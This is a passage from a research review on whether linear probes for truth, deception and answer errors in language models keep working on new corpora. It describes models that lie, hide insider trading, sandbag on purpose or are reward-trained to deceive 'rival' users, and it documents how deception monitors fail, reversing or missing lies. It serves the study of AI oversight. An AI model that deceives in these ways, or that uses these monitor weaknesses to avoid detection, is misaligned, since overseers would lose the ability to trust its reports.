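Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A logistic-regression probe on LLaMA-2-7B-chat was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, which covered factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. A mean-difference probe fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave about 63% accuracy in both settings, which was worse than either probe on TruthfulQA but better than both on the other datasets.

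Liu and colleagues then fitted new probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which come from three other kinds of task. Logistic regression now averaged 69% and the mean difference 70%. When the training data also included examples from the eight test datasets, logistic regression reached 79%. More varied training closed about 60% of the gap between 54% and 79% without any examples from the test tasks.

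Training on more tasks generally raised accuracy, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. Nuisance features would produce this pattern, because more examples from one corpus repeat its accidental correlations, while a new corpus may not share them. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same 41 datasets did better than linear probes, reaching 78% accuracy on the unseen tasks.

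### Harder statements and other tasks

Negating a statement hardly changes the knowledge needed to check it. Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work checking a statement takes. Checking "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" takes the same knowledge as checking the simple city sentences, but also requires counting. At layer 25, probes fitted on simple facts transferred well to negated facts and to pairs joined by "and", but poorly to counting statements. A probe fitted on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe fitted on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained information that the transferred direction mostly missed. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so counting may not be the only reason for the low score.

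Sometimes the new corpus contains little signal for a probe to detect. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) applies Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to factual sentences that a language model generated from trivia questions. Accuracy was too low to be useful even when the training sentences came from the same source, and a better threshold made no significant difference. A low transfer score is therefore evidence against a shared direction only if a probe trained on the target corpus does much better.

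One of the more surprising successes is transfer from arithmetic to facts about cities. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe on equations with a single operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and applied it to affirmative, negated and joined city facts. At layer 25 its average AUROC was 0.96. A probe fitted on equations with two operations transferred weakly to the same facts, but its average rose to 0.96 when the researchers put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it.

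The same change of prompt made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the ones found without it. Several differently worded instructions to judge a statement gave closely aligned directions. Prompts of the same length that didn't ask for a judgement changed the direction less and didn't improve transfer. A probe fitted on bare statements can also lose accuracy when the same statements appear inside a question.

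Azizian and colleagues moved further from simple statements by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets. They labeled each answer correct or incorrect and fitted probes at the last token of the answer. The correctness of a model's own answer is a different target from the truth of a statement it is given. A model that reads that Paris is in Australia usually has the knowledge to recognise the error, but it may have no better information when it gives a wrong answer of its own. In that case, the most accurate probe may be one that detects how difficult the question is or how confident the model is.

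In their tests, probes transferred well among three datasets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). Probes did substantially worse on most other combinations of training and test data, and there was little transfer to or from the biology questions and the two mathematics datasets. Results were similar at layer 21 and the last layer, 28, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the losses. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem, and neither did a more complex probe that could route each answer to one of 16 small networks.

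The losses also make it hard to set a safe threshold. Azizian and colleagues wanted probes to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen dataset. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and 69% at the 80th percentile of tests. A stricter calibration method reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

### One truth direction or many

Azizian and colleagues conclude that a model has several geometries of truth, each specific to a task. They base this on the probes' weights as well as the transfer scores. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well to each other, had one above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59. When they trained the probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, most pairs shared less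 than 15% of their nonzero coordinates. For each dataset, a weighted sum of the other six probes did worse than a probe fitted directly on that dataset.

A low cosine between two probes is weaker evidence that they differ than it appears, because they can still rank examples the same way. If the activations in a test corpus vary only in their first coordinate, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) rank every example identically, although their cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Sparse probes have a related problem. When several coordinates carry the same information, the sparsity penalty may keep a different one in each probe, which lowers their cosine.

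Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct the cosine for this. If C is the covariance of all the activations in the test corpus, their measure for two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ is

w₁ᵀCw₂ / √(w₁ᵀCw₁ · w₂ᵀCw₂).

In the example above, the measure equals 1. In their data, where fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions effectively varied, it accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is less surprising because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test corpus. The probe fitted on that corpus separates its true and false statements almost perfectly, so any probe with similar scores will also do well. Computing the measure requires labels from the test corpus, so it can't predict transfer to an unlabeled one.

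Ying and colleagues favour a view between a single truth direction and many separate ones. They wrote statements that are true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic or within a work of fiction, and added descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe fitted on any one of these five types transferred well to the other four, which is good evidence that the model's representations of them have something in common.

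The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie, including one where the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make probes transfer less well to this kind of lie. Probes fitted on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on such answers in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions.

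In the other corpus, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected. A probe fitted on that corpus scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth types. The labelling rule could explain much of this reversal, because a probe that partly tracks literal truth would have learned it with the sign flipped.

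Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on all their corpora together, and it did well on each. They take this as proof that general truth directions exist. After removing a general direction from the activations, they could fit another, perpendicular to the first, that also worked across all the corpora. After removing several such directions, and others that only some corpora shared, they could still fit probes that worked on a single corpus and were near chance on the rest. The same activations can therefore contain both general and specific directions, and a probe fitted on one corpus may mix them.

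However, a probe can succeed on every corpus it was trained on even if the corpora share no truth feature. If each corpus has its own truth direction, and activations from the other corpora hardly vary along it, the sum of these directions will separate true from false statements in every corpus. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this when a probe fitted on all seven of their datasets performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

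Such a combined probe would fail on an unfamiliar corpus, but a probe that reads a shared feature would still work, so tests on corpora left out of training can distinguish the two. The results support a shared direction for short statements about facts the model has learned, at layers that represent truth separately from association. Probes for the correctness of a model's own answers transfer well among some similar factual questions but perform much worse when moved between trivia and mathematics, so a probe needs labeled examples from each new task before anyone can rely on its score.

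## Deception, error and language probes tested on new corpora

In experiments by Ying and colleagues, probes fitted on true and false statements did poorly on two kinds of lie. Researchers who want to detect when a model is misleading someone therefore often fit probes to distinguish misleading answers from honest ones.

### Deception probes moved between datasets

The best-known result is in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo fitted probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple material, such as statements made under an instruction to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on more realistic scenarios. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and because the test scenarios differed from the training material, these scores already measure some transfer.

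Later studies reuse Apollo's datasets. In the roleplaying dataset, the model answers a question in a simple scenario that gives it a chance to lie. In the insider-trading dataset, it acts as a trader that has used inside information and may hide this. In the sandbagging dataset, it is instructed to perform badly on some tasks and normally on others.

In August 2026, a test of these datasets on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, gave much worse results. The test trained three logistic-regression probes on each model, one per dataset, at the same relative depth Apollo had used. The probes had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from their own datasets, but only 0.468 across the 30 transfers from one dataset to another (six per model).

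The probes fitted on roleplaying ranked the sandbagging answers in the wrong order in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.273 in Gemma-2-9B. The other 25 transfers average only about 0.52, so these five reversals only partly explain the low mean. Flipping the signs of the five reversed probes would raise their AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but labels from the sandbagging data would be needed to show that the signs need flipping.

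The standard errors were at most 0.016, so the choice of test examples can't explain the reversals. The agreement between the five models is not fully independent evidence, because they all read the same texts and would share any quirk in them. The roleplaying answers are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging answers are multiple choice, so some feature of wording or format may have reversed its link with deception, as formality did with truth in the worked example. Probes fitted on the sandbagging data scored at least 0.99 even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that those answers contain an easy shortcut.

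The test did not probe the 70B model, so it doesn't contradict Apollo's result. The 70B model wrote all the responses, so the probes were reading a small model's activations while it processed another model's lies. A small model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question cannot recognise a deliberate mistake.

Kirch and colleagues tested how training on off-policy text, meaning responses the probed model did not write, affects probes for eight behaviours in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025). The source of the training responses often affected scores, but a change of domain lowered them more, especially for deception probes. Off-policy text is therefore unlikely to fully explain the poor transfer.

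### A different layer and no reversal

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also tested a roleplaying probe on sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no reversal. Their probe scored 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the August test. On insider trading, it scored 0.706 when the trader had to report on its conduct and 0.874 when someone asked the trader to confirm that it had not used inside information.

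The two tests probed different layers. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of 32, which earlier work had chosen because probes there transferred well, while the August test used roughly layer 9, about a quarter of the way through the model. Deception probes may reverse only in the earlier layers, as the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues did on negated sentences in the same model. But the two tests also used different labeled examples and fitted their probes differently, so only a sweep over layers with everything else fixed could show whether the reversal depends on the layer.

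Yoo and Skapars also examined what the roleplaying probe had learned. They broke the training activations into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and had a language model describe each one from the examples at its two extremes. Of the five components the probe weighted most heavily, three mainly contrasted denials with admissions, and the descriptions include literal cues such as "No" and "Yes". That would help explain the scores, because a trader who falsely confirms good conduct is denying misconduct, while giving a deliberately wrong multiple-choice answer involves no denial. But the descriptions are only a language model's interpretation of a few examples, and Yoo and Skapars did not test them by intervening on the components.

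### Changes of topic, style and kind of lie

Whether a deception probe seems to transfer depends on what changes between the two corpora. In *Rift* (2026), probes on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct transferred between subjects such as geography and science with an AUROC of 1.0. But every lie in the data followed a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. This nuisance feature stayed the same when the subject changed, so a probe that detected the game would have scored just as well, as *Rift* acknowledges.

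*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data but failed when the style of the text changed. After training on data with more varied styles, they averaged between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from that data. The activations had still contained a usable signal, but the original training data had been too narrow. Transfer between deception datasets was harder, with scores as low as 0.147, and a mismatch between layers did not explain the failures.

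Part of the difficulty may be that deception covers different kinds of behaviour. A bluff in a game, a concealed trade and a deliberate mistake on a test have little in common on the surface, and a model may represent them differently. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The second figure is inflated because the probes were chosen after seeing the results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that a similar gain is possible when the kind of deception is known in advance. The choice of instruction pair used to produce honest and dishonest training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance.

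AUROC can also make a weak probe look more useful than it is. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports five deception probes with AUROCs between 0.571 and 0.722 on out-of-distribution examples. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest examples, they caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the deceptive ones, compared with the 1% that random scores would have caught.

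### Wrong answers to medical questions

Most transfer tests change several things at once, so a low score can't be traced to any one of them. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to separate the effects of writing style, medical specialty and corpus. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing.

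Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters read each question and answer, followed by a request to judge whether the answer was medically correct. Mishra and colleagues fitted probes on the activations at the end of this prompt, using only the textbook versions. On held-out textbook questions, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.775. The table shows how much the AUROC fell under each change.

| Change from the training data | Average loss of AUROC |
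|---|---|
| Specialties absent from training | 0.03 |
| Patient's question | 0.05 |
| Casual writing | 0.08 |
| Clinical note | 0.14 |
| New corpus, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| New corpus, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probes are largely robust to style and specialty but not to some changes of corpus. The evidence on specialty is good. The contrast between style and corpus is less clear, because switching to the clinical-note style reduced performance more than switching to MMLU-medical did. The comparison also favours style, since they used the best layer for each style but kept the layer chosen on MedQA for the new corpora. When they chose the layer from textbook questions alone, the average drop in performance across the other styles rose to 0.16, which is between the drops on the two new corpora.

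On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.56, not far above chance. A probe trained on MedMCQA and tested on MedQA did little better, at 0.61. Question format doesn't explain the low scores on MedMCQA. Its questions are short, while MedQA questions describe a patient at length, so Mishra and colleagues had Sonnet expand 100 MedMCQA questions into patient descriptions, from 14 words on average to 58, and kept the answers word for word. The AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals.

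Mishra and colleagues suspect the wording of MedMCQA's wrong answers, which may be more misleading, though they reach this explanation only by ruling out others. The same probes averaged about 0.73 when Sonnet rewrote the MedMCQA answers as well as the questions, which also suggests that the answers matter. However, Sonnet had also written the training text, so the probes may have learned partly how Sonnet words a wrong answer, and that cue would be missing from the original MedMCQA.

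Text that looks very different from the training data isn't always harder for the probes. On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, they scored 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 on Llama-3-8B, better than on MedMCQA. They did worse on the two smaller models (0.606 and 0.542).

### Errors predicted before the answer

In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether Gemma-3-4B's answers would be wrong. The probes took as input the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any of the answer. The tests covered nine medical corpora, from licensing exams to patient forums, and five corpora in which the model answers from a given passage.

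Fitting a probe on each of nine medical corpora and testing it on the other eight gives 72 transfers. The average AUROC was 0.624 within a corpus and 0.558 across transfers. Individual transfers ranged from 0.378, a moderate reversal, to 0.808. For passage-based corpora, the average was 0.759 within a corpus and 0.709 across the 20 transfers between them. The worst of these transfers, at 0.526, was slightly better than chance.

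Probes did not transfer between the two tasks on average. Those fitted on all the medical corpora averaged 0.500 on the passage-based corpora, and those fitted on the passage-based corpora averaged 0.489 on the medical ones. Scores on single corpora ranged from 0.36 to 0.74, so the averages combine some useful transfers with some reversed ones. The top score is unreliable because its corpus has only eight errors among 130 test questions.

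Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to compare different degrees of shift between training and test data. They scored each probe on how well it identifies unreliable answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. On Llama-3.1-8B with short answers, a small neural network reading the middle layer scored 0.63 when its training and test data came from the same dataset. It scored 0.46 when trained on a range of other datasets, some with the same task, 0.35 when trained on several datasets from a different task, and 0.26 when trained on a single other dataset from the same task. In this comparison, varied training data helped more than a matching task, much as Liu and colleagues found for truth probes.

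The choice of layer affected transfer much more than performance on familiar data. When trained and tested on the same dataset, this kind of classifier scored 0.54 reading the top layer and 0.63 reading the middle layer. The top-layer score fell to −0.12 when the classifier was trained on just one other dataset from the same task. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no training data, scored 0.57 throughout and beat nearly every probe on new data.

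On long answers, such as summaries, the middle-layer classifier scored 0.32 on familiar data and at most 0.12 on any other data. The labelling rule had a large effect on scores. Stacey and colleagues usually labelled answers with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. In one comparison on long answers, probes trained and tested with AlignScore labels scored 0.39. When a language model supplied the training labels and AlignScore still supplied the test labels, the score was −0.08, even though the questions came from the same dataset. A probe can therefore fail to transfer because the definition of "correct" has changed, even when the text and the model stay the same.

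### Language proficiency and grammaticality

Two studies of language probes reached opposite results. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tried to predict language learners' proficiency from the activations of seven models as they processed the learners' essays. They used nine corpora in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). They measured performance with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

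The probes averaged 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same mixture of corpora, but 0.379 on a corpus left out of training. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Linear and nonlinear probes both lost much of their accuracy, as did probes on small and large models.

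The makeup of the corpora explains why the first score was so high. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 are at level A2 or B1, while one of the English corpora has only one essay below B1. A probe that recognised only the corpus could therefore predict the level fairly well, but this would not help on a corpus it was not trained on. The labelling rules also differ. One Portuguese corpus uses the level of the course the learner was attending, while the levels in that English corpus come from judges who compared essays in pairs. Some of the lost agreement may therefore be disagreement between the raters.

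Grammaticality transferred much better. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took the mean difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, each covering one grammatical contrast. They counted a transfer as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher, and at least five percentage points higher, than that of probes fitted on shuffled labels. The success rate rose with model size, from 13% of the datasets in the smallest model to 94% in the largest Qwen model.

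Li and Kim also fitted probes on single BLiMP datasets and tested them on 40 datasets, to see whether a probe fitted on one grammatical phenomenon, such as verb agreement, works on an unrelated one. With activations taken from the end of the sentence, accuracy averaged 6.6 points higher when both datasets concerned the same phenomenon. At the word where the sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump", the advantage was 14 points. Much of the signal is therefore general, particularly at the end of the sentence, but some is specific to the phenomenon.

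Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so these probes could have been detecting probability rather than grammaticality. Li and Kim checked this by fitting probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected probability would have learned to label improbable sentences as grammatical. Instead, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and in some it rose. Averaged over the models, probes for grammaticality succeeded on 56% of the grammaticality datasets, but also on 11% of the datasets about other properties, such as plausibility or truth.

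The two studies set different standards, since a grammaticality probe could count as successful with 56% accuracy, but differences in the data probably explain much of the contrast. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs that differ by as little as one word, so topic, vocabulary and length are nearly the same in both classes and mostly cancel out of the mean difference. Essays by learners at different levels often answer different exam questions, in different languages, and these differences remain in the probe.

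### Lost information or a changed relation

A probe can score low on a new corpus because the activations there contain little information about the label, or because they contain it along a different direction. Only in the second case would a linear probe fitted on the new corpus do well. Let a be the original probe's score on its own corpus, b its score on the new corpus with its weights frozen, and c the score of a probe fitted and tested on the new corpus. The loss then splits into two parts:

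a − b = (a − c) + (c − b).

The first part measures how much harder the new corpus is for a probe of this kind, and the second measures the loss from using the old direction. For the roleplaying probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the August test, a was 0.94, b was 0.16 and c was at least 0.99. The sandbagging data were easier to classify than the roleplaying data, so the whole loss came from using the old direction. The table compares frozen and refitted probes in the deception tests and in the work of Jafar and colleagues.

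| Transfer | Frozen probe (b) | Refitted probe (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying to sandbagging, Llama-3.1-8B, about layer 9 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Roleplaying to sandbagging, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Roleplaying to insider-trading reports, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Between medical corpora, Gemma-3-4B, average of 72 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Between passage-based corpora, Gemma-3-4B, average of 20 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

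In the three deception transfers, the information was present, but the old direction missed much of it or gave reversed predictions. In the medical results, using a direction from the wrong corpus lowers the average score by 0.07, but even a probe fitted on the right corpus averages only 0.62, so most of the shortfall from a perfect score is not due to transfer.

Stacey and colleagues used the same reasoning. Linear probes still performed well when trained and tested on each distribution separately, so they concluded that the information was still present but its relation to the activations had changed. Yoo and Skapars found a more direct sign of such a change at layer 15. They selected the components that best separated honest from deceptive sandbagging answers, then fitted the weights for those components on roleplaying data. The resulting probe scored below chance on sandbagging.

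Two corpora can share a useful direction even when the relation differs between them. Yoo and Skapars used labeled sandbagging examples to select about 14 components. With those components, a probe whose weights came only from roleplaying data reached 0.83, close to the refitted probe's 0.87. The roleplaying activations had contained a direction that worked on sandbagging, but ordinary fitting had mixed it with others that didn't.

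A refitted probe's score can be misleadingly low or high. With few labels, the probe may miss information that the activations contain. On the medical site iCliniq, where only eight of the 130 test answers were wrong, a probe fitted on the site's own data scored 0.479, while one fitted on the other eight corpora scored 0.833. A refitted probe can also score high by using a shortcut in the new corpus. The near-perfect sandbagging scores may well reflect such a shortcut, in which case the activations contain information about the label but not necessarily about deception.

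A low score from a refitted probe leaves another question open, because the model may have discarded the information or the input may never have contained it. Garg separates these cases with two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a few simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from everything the model receives. The distance between them is the headroom, and a probe's result can be expressed as the share of the headroom it recovers:

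(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance, which measures the noise in that estimate. The true effects also vary between studies, by an amount the model must infer. The probe's target was the total precision of the studies, which depends on both sources of variation. Scores are R², the share of the target's variance that a predictor explains. Garg then moved from data dominated by differences between studies to data dominated by sampling noise.

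| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (sampling variances alone) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe on the largest model | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling (all inputs) | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third on the new data, but the highest achievable score fell by even more, because noisier studies provide less information about how much the true effects differ. The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before, so the information was lost in the data, not in the model's representation. The model's own predictions worsened more than the noisier data can explain, with an error more than twice the lowest achievable, although the activations still contained most of the available information about precision.

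Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because the data came from a known formula, but no such formula exists for deceptive answers or medical errors. For most of the published language-model probes, Garg therefore set the ceiling to 1, which can only understate the share recovered and can't show whether a new corpus contains less information. Any method that predicts the labels from the same input gives a lower bound on the ceiling. For example, if physicians could reliably spot the wrong answers in MedMCQA from the text alone, the input would contain enough information, and a low score from a refitted probe would suggest that the model's activations lack that information or that a linear probe can't extract it.

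## Experiments that separate the concept from what accompanied it

Most transfer tests, including the one from roleplaying to sandbagging, change too many things at once to show what a probe learned instead of the concept. Some researchers have therefore built data in which either the concept or one suspected confound is present without the other, so that a probe's scores depend on which of the two it detects.

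### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

The user also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model has to reply with a single letter. The letters and their meanings change at random between trials. Without the code, a probe that seemed to detect truth might only detect which character the model is about to print.

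| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Correct letter | K | L |

Jayabahu trained some models on the game by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for telling allies the truth and for deceiving rivals. Other models received only an instruction to deceive rivals. Logistic-regression probes took the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, as input.

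### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

Someone building a lie detector might fit a truth probe on contexts where the model is honest, which in this game are the ally trials. The prescribed answer on every ally trial is the true bit, so a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would get the same activations and labels and end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It is the extreme case of the two-feature example, in which formality agreed with truth in 90% of the sentences. Collecting more ally trials or testing on held-out ones doesn't help, because the two labels agree on those too.

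On rival trials the labels are opposites. Take one rival trial whose true bit is 1 and another whose true bit is 0. If the first scores higher, the probe has the pair in the right order for truth. For the prescribed answer, the second trial is the positive one, so the same pair is in the wrong order. Every pair that counts as right for one label counts as wrong for the other, and a tie counts as half for both. Therefore

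AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

The equation follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any scores. A truth AUROC of 0.1 on rival trials is the same result as a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.9. Such a low truth score isn't enough on its own to show that a deceptive model has hidden or lost the truth.

### Fitting on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu's remedy, mixed fitting, is to fit the truth probe on ally and rival trials together. The true bit and the prescribed answer disagree on about half of the combined trials, so a probe that detects only the prescribed answer can't match the labels.

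The main test used a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie on every rival trial. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials across three training runs. The mixed-fit probe scored 1.000 in all three, so the true bit was still linearly recoverable from the activations.

However, the comparison changes sample size as well as labels. Mixed fitting used 700 examples and ally fitting only about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. Extra ally trials would have left the same ambiguity, so sample size is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the experiment doesn't measure how much it contributed. Mixed fitting also requires labeled examples of deception, which a monitor's developer may not have.

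The ally-fitted probe with its sign flipped would also have scored high on rival trials (0.994), but the mixed-fit probe is a different direction. Its cosine with the ally-fitted direction was between 0.53 and 0.59 in the final layers of four reward-trained models, whereas a flipped copy's would be −1.

The ally-fitted probe reversed at only some layers. It ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers, and in one of the Gemma runs it began to fail only around layer 26 of 42. Poulis and colleagues found the opposite order for "not", where truth probes failed in early layers and recovered later. In Jayabahu's game, the late layers have to produce a false answer, so a probe there could detect something besides the true bit.

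Two other reward-trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, gave rivals the same value regardless of the secret bit. Their ally-fitted probes did not reverse, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. That would make sense if the probes partly read the model's own upcoming answer, since a constant answer can't affect how rival trials rank. The Gemma result can't separate the model's own answer from the prescribed answer, because the two are identical in a model that always lies to rivals.

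Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had noticed the same ambiguity in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In one of their 12 datasets, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. A probe fitted on Alice's prompts could be reading either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. In middle layers, such probes usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts, and the best method closed 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers, the probes became less predictable. Ambiguous labels can therefore lead to a reversal but don't always, and in both studies the risk was lower in the middle layers.

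### A bit the model has to work out

The prompt in the main game states the secret bit, so the mixed-fit probe may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore built a second version in which the model has to infer the bit. In one prompt, the bit is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. P holds 74 items and Q holds 21, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use "more" instead of "fewer", so neither the quantities nor the rule alone determines the bit.

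In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed-fit probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could decode it by layer 4, so the delay is evidence against simple copying. A probe fitted on two of the four prompt templates worked on the other two, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 on. But this model lied on only about half of its rival trials, and reinforcement learning failed in three attempts to train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred bit. The most striking result, 0.006 against 1.000, therefore comes only from the version that states the bit.

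This second game also produced a reversal with a known cause. Jayabahu fitted a probe on prompts that all used the "more" rule, where the bit depends only on which quantity is larger. On new prompts with that rule, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 8. On prompts with the "fewer" rule, its AUROC was exactly 0 at layers 16 and 20. The probe had learned to compare the quantities and ignore the rule, which gives the opposite of the correct answer on "fewer" prompts. By layer 28 its AUROC on those prompts was 0.939, so the reversal again depended on the layer.

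### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare models or prompts often fit a new probe for each one, so a difference in scores may come from the activations or from the probe. Jayabahu tested this by giving the same Llama-3.1-8B model 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. One version served as the reference. Jayabahu scored each of the other 14 twice on the same held-out rival trials, once with a probe refitted on that version's ally trials and once with a frozen probe fitted on the reference's ally trials.

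The frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on every version, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted scores alone could suggest that some instructions reverse how the model represents truth. On the version with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the ally data could not have shown which would work on rivals.

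The model's rate of lying didn't explain the refitted probes' scores. Under two of the instructions, it deceived rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Refitting a probe on new data sometimes works better than keeping it frozen. When Jayabahu applied mixed-fit probes from the game with a stated bit unchanged to the game with an inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on a reward-trained Gemma model. Probes refitted on the second game reached 1.000. But refitting can test for a concept only if the new training data separate that concept from what accompanies it. The ally trials did not separate truth in this way, so refitting could not test for truth specifically in the comparison of instructions.

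### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

Aliasing also occurs outside artificial games. A model's answers are usually correct when the model judges them correct, so a probe for correctness may be detecting the model's judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for answers that the model misjudged. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors. Lu sampled eight answers per question, kept one correct and one incorrect answer where both occurred, and asked the model to judge each one. Lu counted only confident judgements.

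Correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed can help distinguish a probe for correctness from one for the model's judgement. A probe for correctness should score the correct answers higher. Lu computed the mean difference between correct and incorrect answers on one subject, without using the model's judgements, and applied it to the other subject. In all eight comparisons (four models, with transfer both ways between the subjects), the wrong answers tended to score higher.

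When the two signals conflict, the stronger one determines the ranking, as with truth and association in negated sentences. Lu also estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. The self-judgement direction transferred above chance between the two subjects in every model, but the correctness direction scored below chance for correctness in every corresponding test.

These results cover a selected set of answers that the model confidently misjudged, so they don't establish how common such cases are. A probe that follows the model's self-judgement can still detect many errors that the model would recognise, but it will miss errors that the model confidently judges correct, as would asking the model.

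### Evaluation context and benchmark format

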